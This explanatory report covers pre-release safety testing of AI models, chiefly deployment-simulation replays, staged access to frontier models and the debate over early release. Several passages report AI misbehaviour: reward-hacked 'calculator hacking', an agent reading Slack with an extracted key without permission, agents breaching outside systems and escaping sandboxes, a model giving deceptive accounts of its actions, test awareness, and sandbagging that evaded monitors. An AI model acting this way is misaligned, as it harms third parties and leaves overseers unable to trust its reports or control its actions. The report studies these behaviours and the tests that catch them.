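| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | No test covered sycophancy |
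| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was the closest thing to a public trial, and it correctly showed that people liked the update. But OpenAI had partly trained the model to get a thumbs up, and then counted thumbs up to help decide whether the new version was better. A larger test would probably have produced the same result with more statistical confidence.

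The expert testers had better evidence, although they worried more about the model's tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI chose the numbers over their impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Its first statement also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who enjoys a compliment may notice days later that the chatbot praises everything, and a single rating can't record that.

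OpenAI promised to block launches over faults such as deception and unreliability, even if its only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B test looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the views of people who had talked to the model, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known faults. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

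The promise to block launches seems the most important, since OpenAI already had a warning and went ahead anyway. Volunteers could help if somebody reads their comments, but if OpenAI only counts their ratings, it may repeat the mistake.

### How deployment simulation works

In a deployment simulation, no user receives the new model's replies, so a lab can study a bad model without exposing anyone to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method that OpenAI announced in June 2026. It has five steps:

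1. Take recent conversations with a model that is already public, and choose users' messages from them at random. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the public service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a set of instructions for grading each kind of misbehavior, and count how many replies break the rules. The resulting rate is the forecast.
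5. If the model is released, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

Suppose somebody spent ten minutes planning a kitchen with GPT-5.2, then asked for the total cost of the tiles. The simulation keeps the conversation up to and including that question, but replaces GPT-5.2's answer with a new one from GPT-5.4. Another language model then grades only the new reply.

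The lab can treat the count as a forecast because it chooses the messages at random. Red-teamers try to create the worst conversations they can, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will get a bad reply. The fifth step lets the lab find out how wrong its forecasts were, and outsiders can check too if the lab publishes the forecasts in advance.

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. This matters because a model that notices a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests the figure was at least 98.9%, often because they contained obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

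### How good were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They came from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers left out business accounts, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly apply to ordinary chat.

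They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement to depend on the chatbot. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as presenting invented facts as true.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release, but revised them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until April 21, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit the outcome. However, the final forecasts still came after the model's release.

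Labs would probably benefit most from knowing whether a problem is about to get worse. Among harmful-content categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test. That test uses difficult prompts from real conversations that earlier models handled badly.

This is a good result from a small sample. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. Three of those concerned extremism, and in these neither the old model nor the new one had failed any of the difficult prompts, so the prompts could not indicate a direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. Counting changes of every size, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the difficult prompts 16.

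The simulation did less well against the simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better overall, but they report that the data didn't support this prediction (p = 0.66).

Some of the forecasts show how this happened. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

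| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast that assumed no change would have missed this increase. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

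The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real result would be if the forecast were right. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Lower scores are better. An error in forecasting a common behavior can worsen the score more than a far larger error for a rare one, because it involves more replies. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the one for calculator hacking by a factor of 21, but fabricated facts worsened the average more. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better score.

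The registered figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000, was a copying error that made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. With the error, the simulation seemed ahead overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers found the mistake after seeing the results and, to their credit, corrected it even though this counted against their own method.

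They point out that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in categories chosen because they changed. A lab also can't identify those categories until after the release. Still, assuming no change gives a lab no warning of any changes, so it has good reason to run the simulation even if the simulation's average score is no better.

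OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The real rate also changes after a release, so a forecast that is right for the first week can be wrong by the fourth. In the two earlier deployments and GPT-5's, rates typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions.

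The simulation's error on emotional reliance is worrying because this category, which covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot, is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. The simulation forecast a slight fall, but the rate rose by a factor of about 2.5. It also underestimated the rate of replies that reinforce delusions, though by less. Sycophancy itself wasn't among the 20 categories.

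A replay probably could have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Users noticed it within a weekend, so it was not rare, and comparing a few hundred new replies with the old ones might have made it obvious. But someone would have had to count flattery as a fault, or the automatic search for new misbehavior would have had to recognize it. OpenAI's A/B test had already produced many flattering replies, and the company missed the problem because it was looking at ratings.

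### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 was the first model in which calculator hacking appeared: it used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Calculator hacking was the simulation's best discovery, but also the behavior it forecast least accurately. When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, their automatic search found the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT's conversations during the period. However, they ran the search after release, and calculator hacking was quite common in GPT-5.1, so finding it doesn't show how many less common problems the search would miss.

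For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, more than three times the GPT-5.2 figure, so anyone relying on the forecast would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

The error had two likely explanations. People might have asked GPT-5.4 different things than they asked GPT-5.2, or the simulation might have run the model differently from the real service. To tell these apart, the researchers replayed people's conversations with GPT-5.4 using the same model. This removed any difference in what people asked, so the remaining error had to come from the simulation.

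Most of the error remained. Williams and colleagues suspect this was because they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since dealt with the problem. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5 times. That is encouraging, but they needed GPT-5.4's real conversations to discover the problem, so a lab that skipped the fifth step would have kept trusting a faulty simulation.

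### How rare a failure can a replay detect?

A replay can find only failures that happen in the conversations it includes. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a lab with 100,000 samples has a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if the failure occurs at a rate of about 0.003%.

The figure follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, one reply is free of it with probability 1 − p. If the replies are independent, all n of them are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the chance of none must be 5%:

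(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 100,000 replies, a lab can find failures that occur in about one reply in 33,000, or 0.003%. To find failures a tenth as common, it needs ten times as many replies.

A single odd reply could be a fluke or a grader's mistake, so seeing a failure once may not be enough to recognize it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues wanted to be confident of seeing any new kind of misbehavior at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect that only for failures that occur at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. Even that assumes their search never misses a failure that appears ten times.

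OpenAI says replaying past conversations can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a chatbot that sent a billion messages would do it about 5,000 times. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million of them has only about a 10% chance of including one.

A lab could improve its chances by replaying more of the conversations in which it expects trouble, then correcting the estimate for the unequal sampling. If it made conversations about poisons ten times as common in the sample as in real life, it would count each failure in them as a tenth of a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. Like red-teaming, it would help with dangers that somebody has thought of, but it would not help much with failures in conversations where nobody expects trouble, such as one about kitchen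 tiles.

### Can outsiders use WildChat?

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outside researchers could use WildChat's public ones instead. They had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in those replies with the real rates.

The old conversations worked better than one might expect, given that they were two or three years old and came from much weaker models. In the main study's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. That is significantly better than chance, but probably not accurate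 enough for most people to base a release decision on.

WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although no model available when the conversations took place had this fault. An outsider could therefore have found it without seeing any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's graders could also read the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which outsiders would not have. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though it worsened forecasts of whether a model would conceal its uncertainty by more.

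The forecasts were poor for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehavior connected with such work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a job. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few enormous misses probably account for much of that number, since the average error across all eight misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. The weakness makes sense because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Such conversations provide little evidence about what a model will do after an hour of editing files.

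Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't replay each other's private data. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used an OpenAI model to check the replies for misalignment. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated test of more serious misconduct, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

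This close agreement might mean that everyday faults predict dangerous ones. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another possibility, that Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect everyday faults. They acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favor OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but OpenAI made that one too.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on the files, websites and messages it finds. Reconstructing all of these may be impossible, and running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the damage that the lab wants to predict.

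OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the result of each command. That model has access to what happened in the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and records of how the tools responded in other tasks. It can also look up information on the network but can't change anything there.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

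OpenAI later replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehavior, meaning behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

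The difference between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are other reasons for caution. This simulation was less convincing than the earlier one, and fooled the judge 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement.

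A model might also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and the monitor that flagged misbehavior relied on that reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehavior that was harder to spot. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better than Sol on other alignment tests.

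OpenAI says the result is more useful for judging risks inside the company than for measuring safety outside it. Its engineers work on different tasks from most customers and presumably know more about what an agent might break.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses requests that people made to an older model, so it will include few requests for things only the new model can do. The change in users' requests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused only modest errors, but those were similar chatbots released a few months apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a bigger step, to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Limited use by employees revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access to the model.

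Publicity can also change what people ask. BlenderBot 3 attracted more hostile users after its launch than in the trial beforehand, and replaying the trial's conversations would have missed them.

The method also tests one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That may be true of the average rate for most faults, but it's less reassuring about problems that build up over a conversation, because every earlier reply comes from the older model. If that model replied calmly while a user argued with it, the new one gets a calm conversation to continue, and a lab might never see it turn hostile as Bing did. Flattery could be hidden in the same way, since a model is more likely to write a sensible reply when the previous 20 were sensible.

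One alternative is to have a language model play the user. The system card for Astra includes such tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, and every reply from the model counts toward the score. These tests can reveal failures in long conversations but can't measure how often they will happen, because OpenAI deliberately made the conversations difficult. A simulated user also can't come to depend on a chatbot over several months, or decide to leave a job because the chatbot was encouraging.

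OpenAI presents replay as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests. It says it has already used the results in release decisions, but doesn't describe delaying a launch because of them. The published method also doesn't include a maximum acceptable rate of misbehavior.

To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, OpenAI needed conversations people had already had with GPT-5.2, but the first public version of a chatbot has no such predecessor. A company with hundreds of millions of users can replay last month's conversations, while a new competitor has to use old ones from WildChat or find its own users.

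## Who can try a frontier model first in 2026?

A developer's own staff usually get a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, first. Selected organizations, often ones that defend computer systems, get it next, followed by paying customers. In 2026 OpenAI and Google expanded access through these groups in days or weeks, while Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the general public. OpenAI canceled one model because it did badly in tests. State laws require developers to publish safety information, but don't seem to require a model to pass a test before release.

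| Model | First outside users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Selected users, from April | None for the general public |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A limited set of organizations, September 3 | Paying ChatGPT users and developers, over the following days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Release planned for October | Canceled, September 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Trusted cyber defenders, September 30 | Developers, businesses, scientists and paying consumers, from October 13 |
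| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Paying ChatGPT users and developers, November 17 | Same day |

### Why cybersecurity came first

Anthropic said in early April that it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*). A model that finds a flaw in a program helps the owner repair it but helps an attacker just as much, so whoever gets the model first has an advantage.

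Mythos was still dangerous while private, because somebody could steal it. Around the same time, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work, explaining that Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers".

Francis DeSouza, the operations chief of Google's cloud business, said that April that Google had no plans for a separate frontier model for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. He argued that general models had become good enough at everything. In July, however, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized version of one of its smaller models, and restricted access to it.

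Google's security staff said this would give "frontline defenders a head start" in fixing flaws (quoted in Quartz, 2026). In a test on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, the restricted model found 55 confirmed flaws and the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47. At least on this test, the restriction denied attackers only a modest advantage, although no other model had found ten of the 55 flaws.

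### Private tests that reached outsiders

A private test should at least not affect people who haven't agreed to take part, but several did in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal in Australia in June and that the company's agents breached Hugging Face in July. In late July, Anthropic announced that Claude had accessed three other organizations' systems without permission.

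Claude had escaped from sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run tests, and reached the open internet. Wright thinks these break-ins might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't announced the Hugging Face breach less than two weeks earlier. If so, developers that have reported no break-ins may not have looked for them.

These incidents complicate the case for private testing because the organizations that the models broke into had no choice about being involved. By contrast, people who opened BlenderBot 3's website knew they were talking to an experimental system and could close the page.

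Both companies slowed down. Anthropic briefly stopped its own cyber tests and restarted them after taking measures such as finding and repairing weaknesses in its sandboxes. It also paused outside groups' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and at the end of August it gave no date for resuming them. Pausing the outside evaluations was a sensible precaution, but it meant fewer outsiders could check the ability that had caused the trouble.

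OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, in early August, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards: the breach at Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous abilities.

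### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI defines that level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and new ways of exploiting them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's own staff can now use such a model only after it passes a "blocking alignment evaluation", which tests whether the model does what people intend and respects their limits. OpenAI also isolated its test systems more strictly, encrypted the saved copies of the model and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Google had relied on thousands of employees to find the faults in LaMDA and Bard, but a model that can break into other companies' systems needs testing before employees use it too.

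The public launch on September 3 began with a limited set of organizations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access over the following days to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and to developers through OpenAI's service and Amazon's cloud. The list did not include free users, although ChatGPT had only free users when it launched in 2022.

OpenAI announced the later groups along with the first, so this looks more like a timetable than a staged release in which each step depends on a check. It was also much faster than the release of GPT-2, which OpenAI spread over nine months. In a few days, OpenAI might discover an overloaded server or an obvious jailbreak, but probably not a fault like excessive flattery, which some users notice only after long use.

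The more important limit was on what the model would do. Two days before the launch, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full power, while everyone else would get it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as possibly high risk.

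OpenAI has kept testing Astra since launch by monitoring it for misaligned behavior whenever a customer's task involves tools. The monitoring system is like the one it runs on its own staff's tasks. This lets the company discover faults from real use, as the makers of public demos did, without waiting for users to complain. Complaints would be an unreliable way to find faults if customers flagged as few bad messages as BlenderBot 3's users did.

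### The model OpenAI canceled

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the report. The company had planned to release the model in October for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and had designed it to do harder tasks with less human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" or in how it reported its work to users. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

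Staying within scope means doing only what the user has authorized. An inaccurate report makes a breach worse because the user may never learn that the breach happened.

GPT-6.1 Astra's failure suggests that a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next, even when the two are closely related and come from the same company. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI therefore seemed to be solving this problem until GPT-6.1 Astra.

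The cancellation is the clearest case so far of a developer's own tests stopping a release. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the flattering update to GPT-4o, its only warning was some testers' doubts. This time it had test results on a fault it had already decided to measure, which must have made the decision easier.

Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision to halt but wanted more information about it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate holding back a model that had missed its safety threshold, since nobody would defend selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

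OpenAI soon released other models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, gives test results for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Some of the tests check whether Terra ignores warnings or deceives users, faults similar to those that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it became available that day to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Education users and to developers. OpenAI again rated it Critical for cybersecurity, and rated it High for its ability to help improve AI systems, according to *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI apparently no longer thought that a model at the Critical level had to go to a separate group of users first.

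Outsiders can't easily judge whether seven weeks was enough to solve the problem. After the cancellation, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement would hold in other situations. Real use of GPT-6.2 should eventually provide some of that evidence, if OpenAI publishes what its monitoring finds.

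### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and said it would withhold the model from the public for now. AFP attributed the decision to safety concerns in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Trusted cyber defenders got access first, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026). Google planned to next admit paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, but gave no date for a general launch.

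That launch came 13 days later, on October 13, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Consumers still had to pay for Google's AI Pro or Ultra plan to use the model, as Oberoi (2026) explains in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*.

Google had planned to widen access from the start. The most likely reason it waited is the one it gave in July for Flash Cyber, that defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same tool. There is no sign that the first users found anything that changed the plan.

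A two-week head start is useful to a company that can fix its own website overnight. It is less useful when millions of people have to install an update, because attackers can keep exploiting a known flaw on any machine without it. Defenders will also miss some flaws in those two weeks, and attackers can search for them once they have access to the model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also published that October, covers misuse, resistance to jailbreaks, loss of control and independent testing. It also describes a trusted access program called Fairwind. Its timing improved on that of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which came out weeks after the model.

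### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this.

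The pause applies only to new models, so people can keep using those Anthropic has already opened to the public. It doesn't stop the company from using new models itself, but as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Amodei argues that companies should slow AI development enough to handle the most dangerous period safely. He considers stopping it altogether infeasible and undesirable.

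*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, once its closest allies. The company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have expected the pause to cost Anthropic little, or to prevent an expensive accident. Either way, the rise weakens the argument that a developer can't afford to wait.

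Companies still release ordinary features early as research previews. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, as a research preview for subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan. OpenAI used the label in 2022 for a new kind of chatbot, but it now often describes a new way of using a model that is already public.

### What state laws require

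Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, but only California's is in force so far. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) outline the main duties.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
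| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it assesses and limits serious risks. California's law also requires a report by the time a developer releases a new frontier model. A large developer must use the report to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

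None of these duties requires a model to pass a test before release. A developer could publish alarming results and release the model on the same day. California comes closest, by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer has promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk, the state can penalize it for doing so. But the developer chooses that level, so a cautious company may take on stricter legal duties than a careless one.

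Illinois's audits should help, because someone outside the company will check its work. But auditors will review each developer once a year rather than inspect each model before launch, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 11 weeks.

Amodei wants legislation to go further. His outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has an interest in such a law because it would bind competitors to restrictions Anthropic has already accepted. That is a reason for people outside the industry to write the details, though it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

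### Objections to letting developers choose

When access is restricted, fewer people look for faults, and partners chosen by the developer may be slower to criticize it than members of the public. The Indian complaint about Sydney got attention only after an outsider pointed it out.

The labs have responded by bringing in specialists. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. These specialists can examine a model far more thoroughly than a visitor to a website can. But there are few of them, and they depend on the developer for access. Anthropic, for example, paused the cyber evaluators' work.

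The model can also mislead specialists. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions, and that it broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor. Still, private tests are less reassuring if a model can hide its capabilities.

Another objection is that early access gives some companies a commercial advantage. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included praise from the makers of Devin, a coding agent, who had already run the model on their internal benchmark. Google's argument about a head start justifies giving early access to defenders, but not to a company that sells coding tools. The advantage is small when everyone else waits only a few days. It is more serious with Mythos, which has had no general release.

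Safeguards can also hinder independent security researchers after a launch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stricter cyber protections may constrain some of these researchers' work. A trusted access program can make exceptions, but the developer decides which researchers to trust. The 2021 report on foundation models recommended that a neutral board make much the same decision about early access.

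The hardest objection to answer is that developers judge their own models. Barez called the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra "great news" but said that such choices shouldn't rest on a voluntary process alone. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and complained that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less changes. Wright wrote on September 1 that OpenAI and Anthropic were paying lip service to a slowdown while building new models.

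Since then, OpenAI has given up a planned launch and, according to Stanciuc, suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. Anthropic has paused all general releases. These are real sacrifices, so "lip service" no longer seems fair. But OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed and that GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its filters have improved enough to end the pause.

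## Is it useful, and is it fair, to test AI systems on the public?

OpenAI argues that developers should release AI systems early, because nobody can foresee how people will use them and because small failures now do less harm than large ones later. Critics object that early releases push rivals to hurry, and that they make people subjects of an experiment without the usual protections. Learning from real use is a good reason to release a system when the developer can see the system's failures and undo them, but a much weaker reason to open it to everyone on the first day or to put people who never use it at risk.

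### The case for releasing early

OpenAI defended iterative deployment before it launched ChatGPT. In *Language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), it wrote that there was "no silver bullet for responsible deployment", so it tried to learn about its models' limits and possible misuse at every stage. It started with a small user base, as it had for GPT-3, and tried out risky new uses with a few customers. It also capped how much people could use the models and reviewed safety incidents.

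OpenAI gave a fuller argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three months after ChatGPT's launch. It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without real experience was very difficult. It argued that releasing a series of weaker systems would give people time to adapt the economy and write regulations. Developers could also make their mistakes while the stakes were fairly low, instead of having "one shot to get it right".

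By 2025 OpenAI had tied this argument to its view of how AI progresses. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case the best preparation would be to practice extreme caution on weak models, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects a steady series of more useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a Rorschach test because people who expected a sudden jump thought the release harmed safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

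Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. He seems to be right, since OpenAI released four versions over nine months and studied how people used each.

Sam Altman's account in *Our principles* (April 2026) is closer to Brundage's. He called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". GPT-2's release did turn out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in early 2019.

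OpenAI still prefers wide access. In August 2026, Altman said that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026). But the company has repeatedly allowed for exceptions. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good. In 2025 it said it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed. The 2026 principles also allow the company to give people less power over AI in exchange for more resilience, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*.

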